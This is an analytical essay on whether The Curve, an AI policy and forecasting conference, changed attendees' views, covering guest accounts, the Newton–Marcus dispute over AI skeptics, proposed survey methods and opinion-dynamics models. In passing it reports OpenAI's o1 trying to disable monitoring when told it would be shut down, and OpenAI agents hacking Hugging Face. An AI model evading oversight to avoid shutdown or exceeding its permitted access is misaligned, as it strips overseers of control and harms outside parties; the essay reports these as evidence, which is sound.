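| Plans | Weingarten |
| Their own timeline | None |
| No particular change of view | Lambert, Lee, Mowshowitz |

### Opinions of other groups

Sam Hammond told Second Thoughts that the biggest update for him was how much the groups at the conference still had to learn from each other, and how easily they could talk. He also thought the event helped Washington policy people see what San Francisco technologists see. If he's right, some of the policy people presumably went home expecting more from AI, or expecting it sooner. But Hammond was describing the event's general effect on visitors and didn't mention anyone whose forecast had changed.

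According to *reflections on the curve 2025*, Gordon Worley, who thought the event had built trust between the camps, noticed that some policy people had "oh shit" moments there. This was as close as any of the writers came to describing a changed forecast, and Worley was describing other people. Someone can also be shocked by what AI already does without changing their forecast of when it will match people at everything.

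Sabrina Ross of Meta thought that people who fear AI and people who are excited by it often start from the same facts but differ in their "sense of pace, control, and trust." She found that both groups want AI companies to be more open. Those who fear AI hope openness will help catch dangerous behavior early, while those excited by it think openness will help people trust and adopt the technology. Their agreement is useful to a legislator drafting a disclosure rule. But a timeline is roughly an estimate of pace, so by Ross's account the guests still disagreed about timelines.

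Meeting people can also improve a guest's opinion of them without making their ideas more convincing. Pariser left the 2025 conference believing that Jack Clark and his colleagues at Anthropic were sincere and worried. But he still thought their strategy of building dangerous AI to get it regulated was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to founding Shell to compete with Exxon so that Shell could be open about the harm oil does.

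Sometimes a guest comes away thinking less of the other side. After a talk by Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, Mowshowitz wrote in *Bending the Curve* that her case against a school built around AI "sounded suspiciously like a call to protect jobs". Weingarten remembered the same talk for the helpful suggestions people brought her afterward. An organizer who asked only Weingarten would have counted the talk as successful dialogue.

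### Alliances, plans and ideas

Clark came away thinking that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right both worry AI might badly damage society, and so both think companies should be very careful about deploying it. He suggested that the two groups could form a coalition. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, had come to make people care about privacy. An AI assistant connected to someone's email, calendar and home sensors will have a lot of information about them, and governments will want access to it. She hadn't expected leaders from both the right and the left to agree on this so much.

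Neither alliance requires anyone to change a forecast. A person can object to an assistant that reads their email whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060, which probably made agreement easier. Clark's coalition looks less stable. Many safety researchers would welcome superintelligence if somebody could make it safe, while Joe Allen, a Steve Bannon ally who spoke at the conference, opposes merging people with machines at all. They could campaign together for a delay and later disagree about its purpose.

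Givens asked whether shared concerns would lead to shared action, and Leicht is the only one of the fourteen who looked for an answer, a few weeks after the conference. He found mixed results. Safety advocates had backed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which confirmed many people's fears about them, and accelerationists had attacked Anthropic and SB 53, a California AI safety law, on social media. But Sriram Krishnan of the White House had published a thoughtful post about his disagreements with the safety movement, and many safety advocates had replied in the same spirit. Krishnan also asked for more conversations between people with short timelines and skeptics such as Sayash Kapoor. Leicht was pleased because the conference had just hosted one, but he didn't show that the conference had prompted the request.

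Weingarten reported the most concrete plan, hoping to add what she had heard about student privacy and AI safety to her union's training for teachers. Nathan Lambert, who gave a talk about freely downloadable AI models, resolved to get better at such talks and to spend more time with the communities the models affect. Plans are easier to verify than opinions. For example, someone could compare the union's training materials from before and after October 2025 without relying on anyone's memory of the weekend.

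Pariser came to think that researchers focus too much on making each AI model behave well. He expects billions of AI systems with different goals to compete, cooperate and fight, much as people do, and a society needs courts, markets and social workers as well as well-brought-up individuals. He admitted that he already liked this social and political approach, so the conference seems to have given him a new use for it. That is worth something, but it is a smaller change than the word "realized" usually suggests in a conference report.

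### What nobody reported

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "not much has changed" in his near-term views, though repeating his arguments all weekend had refined them. Timothy B. Lee took part in a role-playing exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo organized and went to a talk by Nate Soares, who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Later that month, Lee wrote in Understanding AI that he still didn't think human-level AI was very close. He had found himself agreeing with a podcast interview with OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who expected the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents that AI leaders had promised.

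Mowshowitz, who takes rapid progress seriously, was just as unmoved by the people who expected slow change, though he enjoyed their sessions as an exercise in imagining a world "almost certainly very different from our own". He hadn't seen the skeptics change their minds either. He complained that he couldn't remember a single economist admitting that forecasts of an extra 0.5% or 1% of annual growth from AI were already wrong, since spending on data centers alone had exceeded them. An economist might reply that those forecasts were about AI making the economy more productive, and that building data centers doesn't show that it has.

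Some guests had little reason to care who was right about timing. Jedidah Isler of the Federation of American Scientists heard several views of how quickly AI will improve and concluded that under all of them AI would move far faster than government. If her advice would be the same under each view, she would gain little from spending the weekend settling which was right. In the organizers' collection, only Helen Toner mentioned timelines by name. She had argued with a young researcher about whether bears can learn to juggle three balls, and she insisted that this had a serious connection to the subject but refused to explain it.

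Fourteen accounts are too few to show that nobody's timeline changed. Suppose the writers were a random sample of the 350 guests, and anyone whose timeline had changed would have said so. If 19% of the guests, more than 60 people, had changed their timelines, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the fourteen writers was among them. If only half of those who changed would have mentioned it, twice as many guests could have changed with about the same chance that none of the accounts would mention it.

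Opinion at the conference changed from one year to the next. According to Mowshowitz, people in 2024 often claimed that AI wouldn't be as important as the internet. By 2025, he thought that claim was fast becoming impossible to make seriously. Pariser found a general sense at the 2025 conference that recursive self-improvement was possibly a few years away, possibly much more. A year later, most people he spoke with expected it to begin within three to six months unless something changed. One influential employee of an AI company compared October 2026 to December 2019, when few people had noticed the virus that was about to shut down the world.

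Different people attended each year, and all of them had followed a year of news. Newton attributed the greater urgency of 2026 to two causes outside the conference. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published blog posts about their progress toward recursive self-improvement. News can also reduce urgency. Mowshowitz observed that many of the shortest timelines had lengthened during 2025.

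### Who writes, and what they remember

After the 2025 edition, the organizers asked "a few" of the 350 guests for their reflections and put parts of the replies in bold type. They had already used praise from the first edition to advertise the second. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's announcement quoted six people, all delighted with the event, including one who was relieved that it "did not feel like an awkward Thanksgiving". Hammond was one of the six, and the organizers also asked him for his reflections in 2025.

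Other writers had ties to the event. Worley worked there in exchange for attending. Dean Ball (2025) began *The Future and Its Friends* by thanking the organizers, and Steve Newman, who recommended the essay to his readers, disclosed that Ball sits on the institute's advisory board. Their accounts may all be sincere, but guests who were bored or learned nothing have little reason to write about the event.

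Unhappy accounts are therefore scarce. Allen joked that he had worn "neural prophylaxis" and tried to avoid thinking too much, but enjoyed himself and found it hard not to learn. He didn't say what he learned. The guest who claimed to work for a rogue AI found it slightly unreal that people could talk about the end of the world while behaving as if at any other conference. The organizers also thanked "constructive critics like Boaz" (presumably Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who attended), so at least one guest told them they could do better.

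Skeptics have written little about the event. Lee and Lambert doubt that AI will soon do everything people do, but both write about AI for a living and think it is very useful. An account by someone who considers the whole subject overblown, and who came once and left unconvinced, would be more informative than one by another enthusiastic policy analyst.

Memory introduces an error that probably runs in the other direction. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on busing, the policy of sending children to more distant schools to achieve racial integration. The students later discussed busing in groups, each of which included a well-prepared student who was secretly working with the researchers and argued against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. When the researchers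 asked them to recall their original opinions, they remembered opinions close to their new ones.

A guest who arrived at The Curve expecting AGI in 2045 and left expecting it in 2035 may likewise remember always having expected it around 2035. Accounts written after the event can therefore miss real changes of mind, even when the writers are honest and keen to report them. The list of one guest's changed opinions that Newman cited after the first edition is better evidence than general praise, but it would be more convincing if that guest had written down the old opinions before arriving.

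### America in One Room

Political scientists have measured how discussion affects people's opinions using deliberative polling, a method James Fishkin of Stanford University developed. They survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants meet for a few days, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree with each other. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus. At the end, they answer the original questions again in private.

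In September 2019, a project called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters from around the United States to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group stayed at home and answered the same questions as the participants before and after the weekend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues reported that Republicans and Democrats had moved much closer together on policy and come to like each other more.

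Some opinions changed a lot over the weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from about four in five to about two in five. Among Democrats, support for giving newborns government-funded bonds fell from about three in five to one in five.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by Fishkin, Bolotnyy, Lerner and colleagues, reports a follow-up about a year after the event. The people who had gone to Texas still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote, whether they voted, and how they voted. The researchers attributed this to the weekend making participants more politically engaged. A few days of conversation can evidently affect what people do a year later, but this doesn't prove that the participants kept their new opinions about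 bonds or immigration.

The Curve would probably produce smaller changes. Most voters have never thought hard about bonds for newborns, so an hour of discussion may be the first time they hear an objection. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Kapoor have heard most of the objections to their views and have published replies. Researchers also assigned the voters to groups, whereas people at The Curve can leave a conversation when it turns to timelines.

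A deliberative poll measures opinions about what the government should do, which later events can't simply prove wrong. If Republicans and Democrats moderate their views after hearing each other out, many people will consider that an improvement in itself. But if two camps of forecasters converge, the only effect may be that some people have moved away from the right answer.

### A test for The Curve

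The organizers could copy the surveys without the random sample by asking each guest for the probability of one clearly defined milestone by a fixed date, such as the arrival of the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder by the end of 2030. Asking for a probability is better than asking for a year, because some people think the milestone may never arrive.

Guests would fill in a form shortly before the conference, just after it, and six months later. The first form should go out after the organizers have decided whom to admit. If it were part of the application, people who know that The Curve looks for guests who expect transformative AI might overstate that expectation to get in. The comparison group would be people the organizers admitted who couldn't come. They would fill in the same forms on the same days, so the same news would reach both groups.

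The invented figures below show why this matters. Each group has 100 people, and a major AI incident happens during the winter.

| Average probability of the milestone by 2030 | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | 50% | 58% | 62% |
| Comparison group | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| Extra rise among guests, in points | | 7 | 4 |

The guests' forecasts rose by 12 points over six months, but the forecasts of people who stayed at home rose by 8, so the conference accounts for at most 4 points of the increase. Someone who surveyed only the guests would have attributed all 12 points to the conference.

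Even those 4 points might be due to chance. Suppose the changes in people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average change in a group of 100 then has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which we multiply by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of about 5.5 points in each direction. The 7-point difference just after the conference is therefore distinguishable from zero, but the 4-point difference six months later is not, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 1.5 points to a rise of 9.5.

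A test of this size would reliably detect only a large effect. If the conference raised forecasts by 5.5 points, the test would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the effect would have to be about 8 points. Halving the margin of error would take 400 people in each group, more than attended in 2025, so the organizers might have to combine several years. The margin would also halve, without adding participants, if individual changes varied by 10 points instead of 20.

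The organizers may have trouble finding 100 people who were admitted but stayed away, but the comparison group can be small if most guests take part. With 300 guests and 50 people who stayed away, the margin is about 6 points, only slightly wider than with 100 in each group.

A more serious problem is that the people who stay away may differ from those who attend. Some will have a sick child or a clash of dates, but others may have decided that AI timelines aren't worth a weekend, and they might have reacted differently to the winter's news whether or not they attended. A lottery would solve this. If 200 suitable people applied for the last 100 places, the organizers could draw names and survey the people who weren't picked. They could hold separate draws for AI company employees, union officials and academics to preserve the mix of guests they want.

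An average can also hide convergence between the two sides, which is what the organizers most want to know about. Suppose half the guests begin at 20% and half at 80%, and they finish at 30% and 70%. The average stays at 50%, but the gap between the two halves shrinks by a third. The results should therefore be broken down by starting estimate. Extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer a second time, because some of them partly reflected mistakes or passing moods. The comparison group would show how much of the convergence is due to this.

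The same forms could test the other changes guests have described. Each person could guess the opposing camp's average answer. If safety researchers' guesses about accelerationists became more accurate over the weekend, and the comparison group's did not, Hammond would have good evidence that the groups had learned about each other. After six months, participants could report on the form whether they had worked with anyone from another camp since the conference, which would show whether coalitions like the one Clark imagined had formed.

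To find out whether people's forecasts had also improved, the organizers would need a few questions that could be settled within the six months. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A guest who moves from 40% to 70% improves from 0.36 to 0.09 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.16 to 0.49 if it doesn't. Averaged over many guests and a dozen questions, these scores would begin to show whether the weekend had made people better forecasters or only more confident.

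Many people won't return the third form, and they are probably the ones the conference affected least. If 60 of 100 guests reply and have moved by an average of 10 points, while the other 40 haven't moved at all, the true average is 6. To get more replies, the organizers could refund $50 of each guest's ticket when the last form arrives, and pay people in the comparison group the same amount for theirs.

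## How attendees' reports reach people who were not there

Most people who know about The Curve have never attended. They learn about it from guests' newsletters and podcasts, which cover whatever each guest found striking. Casey Newton and the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose both attended in 2024 and discussed the weekend on their podcast, Hard Fork. The Golden Gate Institute for AI later advertised the 2025 conference with a quotation from Roose, who had felt that history was happening there. After the 2025 conference, the organizers' newsletter, Second Thoughts, ran articles by three guests and recommended five more published elsewhere. Two of those five, by Nathan Lambert and Timothy B. Lee, included some doubts about rapid progress.

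Nobody has measured whether attendees' reports changed any reader's forecast. Readers can check how fairly the writers described people who did not attend, and the first edition led to a public dispute about that.

### Newton's two camps

Newton published the essay on AI skepticism in Platformer on December 5, 2024, eleven days after the first edition ended. His main lesson from the weekend was that critics who build or study AI see it very differently from critics who post about it on social networks and in newsletters. He associated the first group with the view that AI is "real and dangerous" and the second with the view that it "is fake and sucks", and he sided with the first.

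Newton summarized the outsiders as arguing that language models predict text without understanding it, and that making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains. In his summary, they consider these limits permanent and conclude that the industry will probably never earn back its investment. Newton added a conclusion that he thought people rarely stated: superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and the market for language models will collapse as the market for NFTs, a type of digital collectible, did. He wrote that he had come to associate this view with Gary Marcus.

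Newton argued that AI is real, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year. He also kept a file of surprising uses, such as helping a bank halve its customers' losses from scams and detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He argued that AI was also improving, noting that GPT-4 had correctly answered the questions Marcus once used to expose an earlier model's mistakes.

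Newton's evidence of danger was thinner. Amazon's security chief had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, though that count doesn't show how many attackers used AI. OpenAI had also tested its o1 model by giving it information suggesting that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down, and the model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton conceded that OpenAI had left the model free to misbehave.

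All this is good evidence that AI is useful and that some models will resist control in tests. It has little bearing on when superintelligence will arrive, since 300 million people could use a technology even if it had little room left to improve.

Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* blamed the conference for the essay, accusing Newton of repeating the industry's talking points after a weekend focused on AI safety. But Newton had been adding to the file all year, and he wrote that it had convinced him, more than anything else, that AI would transform human life. The conference seems to have influenced how he sorted the critics more than what he expected from AI. He had just spent a weekend with the insiders and knew the outsiders mainly from their posts.

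### The skeptics reply

Marcus replied a day later in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He agreed with Newton that governments should immediately prepare for more dangerous AI. He would bet heavily that the gains from language models were shrinking, but he thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to act.

Marcus's main complaint was that Newton had assigned him a view he doesn't hold. He does expect AGI, though not soon, and he expects language models to be only one of several tools involved. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come, and Newton published the essay two hours after receiving his notes. Later in the essay, Newton admitted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake and sucks, but still held him partly responsible because his arguments help people who do.

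Marcus also thought AI could be both "fake" and "dangerous". An AI that can't tell fact from fiction is well suited to producing propaganda, and it could get the wrong people killed if an army used it to select targets. As for the questions GPT-4 got right, Marcus told Newton that companies often train new models on examples critics publish, so a model can pass those and still fail slight variations.

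David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, made a related argument about ShotSpotter, a system of microphones sold to police departments that is supposed to locate gunfire. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he recalled that in 2012 The New York Times covered worries that the microphones might invade people's privacy. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found the system wasted officers' time. People debating privacy had assumed that the product worked, and meanwhile cities spent millions on something too inaccurate to rely on. Conference guests who all expect AI to be transformative can easily make the same mistake by discussing what a system will do to society before asking whether it works.

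In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley (2024) objected that Newton had reduced a varied movement to one man, Marcus. Riley listed at least nine kinds of skeptic, the last consisting of Marcus alone.

| Kind of skeptic | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | Language models match patterns well but reason poorly |
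| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Fluent language doesn't prove understanding |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | AI may degrade a basic form of human expression |
| Education skeptics | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Students may stop doing the thinking that school should teach |
| Social and cultural scholars | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Powerful companies use AI at the expense of everyone else |
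| "Neo-Luddite" commentators | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | AI is a bad business that harms workers |
| Skeptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Timothy B. Lee | AI can do harm but won't kill everyone |
| Technical skeptics | Sean Trott, Chomba Bupe | People should understand what the systems can't do |
| Gary Marcus | | Several of the above |

Riley asked whether each of the first eight groups believes AI is fake or sucks. He answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, and he thought Newton had mistaken that one group for the whole movement. When Riley pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and a website called Pivot to AI.

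The list also undermines Newton's division between insiders and outsiders. Chollet had recently left Google, and the cognitive scientists listed include Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind, so some people who doubted that bigger language models would lead to AGI had built AI themselves. But Riley's definition of skepticism is very broad. Several of his groups mainly criticize AI's present harms and could agree with Daniel Kokotajlo about timelines without contradicting themselves.

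Newton's label had some basis. Karpf admitted that anyone who searched his social media posts would find him saying that AI is fake and sucks, probably while laughing at a headline. But Newton used a label that describes how some skeptics joke to answer their arguments.

### Newton's follow-up and the question of an invitation

Newton responded on December 9 with *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* in Platformer, which he put behind a paywall, so many people know it only from others' descriptions. Karpf reported the next day that Newton still considered his framing fair, and Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, thought Newton had basically doubled down.

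The fullest description of Newton's essay comes from Marcus, an angry opponent. According to Marcus's *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Newton accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty about how fast AI had improved and said that few of them cared whether bigger models would lead to superintelligence. Marcus replied that hardly any skeptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022, and that the question about bigger models had been central to his newsletter since its first post. He challenged Newton to have him on Hard Fork, along with the AI researcher Abeba Birhane and the writer Edward Ongweso Jr., who had also attacked the essay.

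It is unclear whether Marcus could have had that conversation at The Curve. The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists him as a past guest, but its list combines 2024 with 2025, when he was on a panel with Lee. Neither of his replies to Newton mentions the conference. If he had been there in 2024, he would probably have mentioned it when complaining that a fellow guest had misrepresented him, so he most likely wasn't. His absence wouldn't show whether the organizers invited him.

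### Two more years of evidence

Newton was closer to the truth about the pace of progress. In December 2024 Marcus argued that improvement had slowed, citing a new Gemini model that scored 35.1 on one test, up from its predecessor's 34.3. He also noted that the heads of Microsoft and Google were saying AI would need new breakthroughs. Anyone who concluded from this that AI was about to level off would have been badly wrong. In November 2026, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

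The proof also weakens the objection that models merely learn the answers to published questions, because there was no published answer to learn. But it doesn't show that Claude is reliable, since a system can prove a great theorem and still make elementary mistakes elsewhere. Much of Marcus's criticism is about such mistakes.

Marcus had told Newton that if generative AI kept improving, it would probably be because developers added something besides more data and computing power. He can claim some credit for this prediction, though it was hard to get wrong because it allowed for improvement from any other source. OpenAI's o1 already worked differently from earlier models, by reasoning at length before it answered. Claude's proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That combination resembles the mix of language models and rule-based software that Marcus has long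 recommended.

It is still unclear whether he was right that the industry's huge investment was unlikely to pay off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales have grown quickly, but a company can increase sales without making a profit.

Karpf asked whose wrong predictions people should forgive. He recalled Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf prefers to be least forgiving toward the most powerful people, since their forecasts attract money and can block alternatives. This is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinize, but it doesn't help much with estimating what will happen, because a company's forecast can be both self-serving and correct. Karpf gave Marcus a point when GPT-5 was late, but the delay turned out not to mean that progress had stalled.

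None of this makes Newton's summary of his opponents more accurate. He advised people to plan for a world in which AI keeps improving, and Marcus, the skeptic he criticized most, had asked for almost the same thing.

### The room and the world outside in 2025

Accounts of the second edition attacked outsiders less, but they strongly conveyed that the guests were somewhere special. Leicht, who described the Bay Area's "hidden conversation", collected examples from other guests. The journalist Kylie Robison noticed while checking in that Yoshua Bengio was next in line. The writer Afra Wang saw Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, across a table and decided that this was "the room where it happens".

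Being in a room with powerful people is a good way to find out what they plan to do. Employees of AI companies may also have seen models that the public hasn't, which helps them forecast the next year or so but helps much less in forecasting how quickly hospitals and law firms will reorganize around AI. People who read attendees' reports get the excitement without the private information, so the excitement gives them little reason to change their views.

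Leicht worried that public debate outside the conference was drifting toward whatever works in a 30-second clip from a Senate hearing, and that the guests might split up and join the larger political factions forming around AI. He urged safety advocates and accelerationists to cooperate before both lost influence, and to think twice before spending political money against someone nearly as optimistic about technology as themselves. This is shrewd advice for insiders, but he presents outsiders mostly as a political force to guard against, and they may reasonably wonder whether anyone at the conference would listen to them.

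Hashim tried to explain each side to the other. Leaving the conference felt to him like coming back from the Moon. Guests had been discussing what an AI boom would mean for democracy's survival, while people elsewhere were asking whether the market could survive an AI crash. Josh Achiam of OpenAI led a discussion of whether AI systems might be treated as persons and who should govern space. Hashim argued that if the guests were right, even another Great Recession would be minor compared with what was coming, but that they should still take a crash seriously because it would make preparation harder.

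He was careful to say "if", but he gave the skeptics at the event only one parenthetical sentence and didn't describe what any of them thought. His readers learned what believers were worried about but not how Kapoor would have answered.

The two conversations Hashim contrasted are also compatible. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still changed the world. Later in the same newsletter, Hashim quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman calling many parts of AI "kind of bubbly", so people building the technology were discussing a bubble too.

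### A limit on intelligence, from unnamed speakers

On October 6, 2026, two days after the third edition ended, Newton published the original report on the calls to limit AI's intelligence. He called such a limit the most striking idea he had heard at the conference and pointed out that a strict version would amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

Newton suggested that companies could, for example, set a limit by restricting the use of their best models for AI research, capping the computing power a system gets or the number of copies it may run, or refusing to release models above a certain level. The first option would slow progress without setting a final level, while a limit on releases would let a company keep a more powerful model for itself. Two speakers who both want "a limit" might therefore oppose each other's policies. Newton added that nobody yet has the means to enforce such rules,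 which no single company or country could impose.

Readers can infer that at least two speakers raised the idea and felt able to do so in front of colleagues and rivals, but not how common the idea was. The agreement that Newton noticed could have been among only a few speakers. Suppose 10 of a conference's 100 speakers favored a limit, and a reporter heard a random 20 of the 100. The reporter would hear at least two supporters about 64% of the time, and more often if the reporter chose sessions about slowing AI down.

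Readers also can't tell what the speakers stood to gain. A company might favor a limit that holds back its rivals, whether they are behind it or ahead. Newton cited public remarks, including a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the calls at the conference also came from executives, which Newton never says. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If the speakers were named, readers could judge whether that connection had affected whose ideas he found striking.

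Slowing AI down was already a public cause by then. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amodei had urged companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and that Altman and Elon Musk had since taken the same position. According to Pariser, more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. Newton was receptive too, and had asked in an earlier Platformer headline whether people should listen to the industry's pleas for a slowdown. The newer idea was a ceiling on the level AI could ever reach, rather than a limit on how fast it got there.

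Some outsiders would find the discussion pointless. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, told the panel covered by The Harvard Crimson that he puts the probability of AGI at zero. Newton acknowledged that whether a limit seems meaningful depends on whether someone thinks superintelligence is possible with current models. But an article about how to restrict superintelligence won't do much to persuade someone who thinks current models can't produce it.

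On November 30, eight weeks after the conference, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman publicly proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The idea could have spread from the Berkeley conference to OpenAI, or from OpenAI to the conference if the unnamed speakers included people from OpenAI. The conference speakers and OpenAI could also have each been reacting to the Hugging Face hack. Altman had already supported slowing down before the conference began.

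OpenAI's version included names and suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Readers could compare the two positions and consider what each company would gain from its position.

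## Whether a yearly event can shift a local consensus

When The Curve ends, the guests who live in the Bay Area go back to work with people who weren't there. Someone who has grown more doubtful about short timelines may tell a few colleagues, who will probably answer with their reasons for expecting AGI soon. The doubt could spread, or it could fade within weeks.

### How opinions spread by averaging

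The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this process in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) writes this as x(t) = Mᵗx(0), where x(0) is the list of starting opinions, M is the table of weights each person gives to everyone's opinion, and t is the number of rounds.

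Suppose a local puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% and a visitor puts it at 20%. In each round of discussion, the local gives the visitor's opinion 30% of the weight, while the visitor gives the local's opinion 10%. After one round they are at 62% and 26%, and after two, 51% and 30%. If they keep talking, both approach 35%.

That figure is a weighted average of the two starting opinions, with a quarter of the weight on the local's and three-quarters on the visitor's. The visitor has three times as much influence because the local listens three times as much as the visitor does, whether or not the visitor knows more about AI. In a larger group, influence also depends on who is listening, so convincing one person everybody trusts can matter more than convincing ten people who are never consulted.

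### What a few attendees can change

Suppose every local starts at 80% and every visitor at 20%. Five percent of the locals attend the conference and give the visitors' view a quarter of the weight, which brings them down to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. The visitors then leave, and the locals talk among themselves until they agree again.

If all locals have equal influence, they settle at 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 65, or about 79%. The community has then moved by less than one point, even though the weekend moved the attendees by 15. If each attendee has ten times the influence of someone who stayed away, the attendees count as 50 people for every 95 others. The community then settles at (50 × 65 + 95 × 80) / 145, or about 75%.

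Some guests probably have that much influence. They include leaders of AI companies, and Pariser wrote in 2025 that you couldn't throw a rock "without hitting someone with a large Substack following". But 5% is probably too high. If 150 of that year's 350 guests were locals, 5% would imply a community of only 3,000, and more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top AI companies signed a single letter in 2026. In a community of 10,000, the same 150 people would lower the average by about 0.2 points if they had as much influence as everyone else, or 2 points if they had ten times as much.

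Small effects can add up over the years. The table's assumptions are that attendance stays at 5% and that each year's attendees move their answers a quarter of the way toward the visitors' answer, which is always 20%.

| Editions held | Local average, equal influence | Local average, attendees with ten times the influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% |
| 10 | 73% | 44% |

Ten yearly conferences could therefore shift the local consensus if the attendees were influential enough. But that would take a decade, and most of the people involved expect AGI before then.

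All these figures assume that nobody learns anything new about AI in the meantime, that every local can be reached through some chain of acquaintances, and that everyone gives some weight to other people's opinions. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) calls a person "stubborn" if they give all the weight to their own opinion. If the attendees came home stubborn and everyone else stayed open to persuasion, the whole community would eventually drift down to 65%. But plenty of people in the Bay Area have staked their careers on short timelines, so they are at least as likely as the attendees to be stubborn.

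Averaging may be unrealistic. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) argues that it gives distant opinions too much influence, so that one person could shift a whole group by taking an ever more extreme position. The paper proposes instead that people move to the weighted median of the opinions around them, the point with half the weight on either side. Under that rule, an attendee who returns at 65% to colleagues at 80% goes back to 80%, and the colleagues don't move. Even ten times the influence wouldn't help if the attendees were spread evenly, because they would have only 34% of the weight. To shift their colleagues, attendees would need to make up most of the people those colleagues listen to, which is a reason to invite six members of a ten-person team rather than one member from each of six teams.

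People may also keep part of their earlier view. *An energy-based interaction model for population opinion dynamics with topic coupling* (2016) describes an extension by Friedkin and Johnsen in which everyone keeps giving some weight to their initial opinion. Suppose that weight is half, and that attendees count their post-conference 65% as their initial opinion. The average is still about 79%, but the attendees stay near 72% and everyone else near 80%. This may matter more than the small change in the average suggests, because people in a local consensus rarely hear a challenge to it, and now one person in 20 can offer one.

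### What visitors take home

Visitors' colleagues can also pull them back toward their original views. Suppose a policy analyst from Washington arrives at 20% and gives the locals' 80% equal weight because they build the technology. The analyst goes home at 50% to 19 colleagues who are still at 20%. If everyone in the office has equal influence, the office settles at 21.5%. If the analyst has ten times the influence of each colleague, it settles at about 30%.

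The analyst makes up 5% of the office, the same share as the attendees in the Bay Area example. With ten times the influence, the office moves by 10 points and the Bay Area by only 5, because the analyst changed their mind twice as much. That much influence is also more plausible in Washington, where the analyst may be the only person in the office who has just spent a weekend with AI company executives. If The Curve's main effect is the one Hammond praised, that people in Washington learn from people in San Francisco, the conference spreads the Bay Area consensus more than it weakens it.

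This would be good if the locals are right. But it may not happen, because a skeptical visitor might give the locals' opinions hardly any weight, or might hear their arguments and find them weaker than expected.

### When discussion makes a group more extreme

In the DeGroot model, nobody ends up outside the group's initial range of opinions, but people in real groups often do. Psychologists call this group polarization, in which people who lean the same way talk to each other and end up leaning further.

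In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this on 63 citizens of Colorado (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They recruited liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. To make sure people fit their city's reputation, the researchers asked what they thought of Vice President Dick Cheney, and sent home anyone in Boulder who liked him and anyone in Colorado Springs who didn't. They then formed five liberal and five conservative groups, usually of six people.

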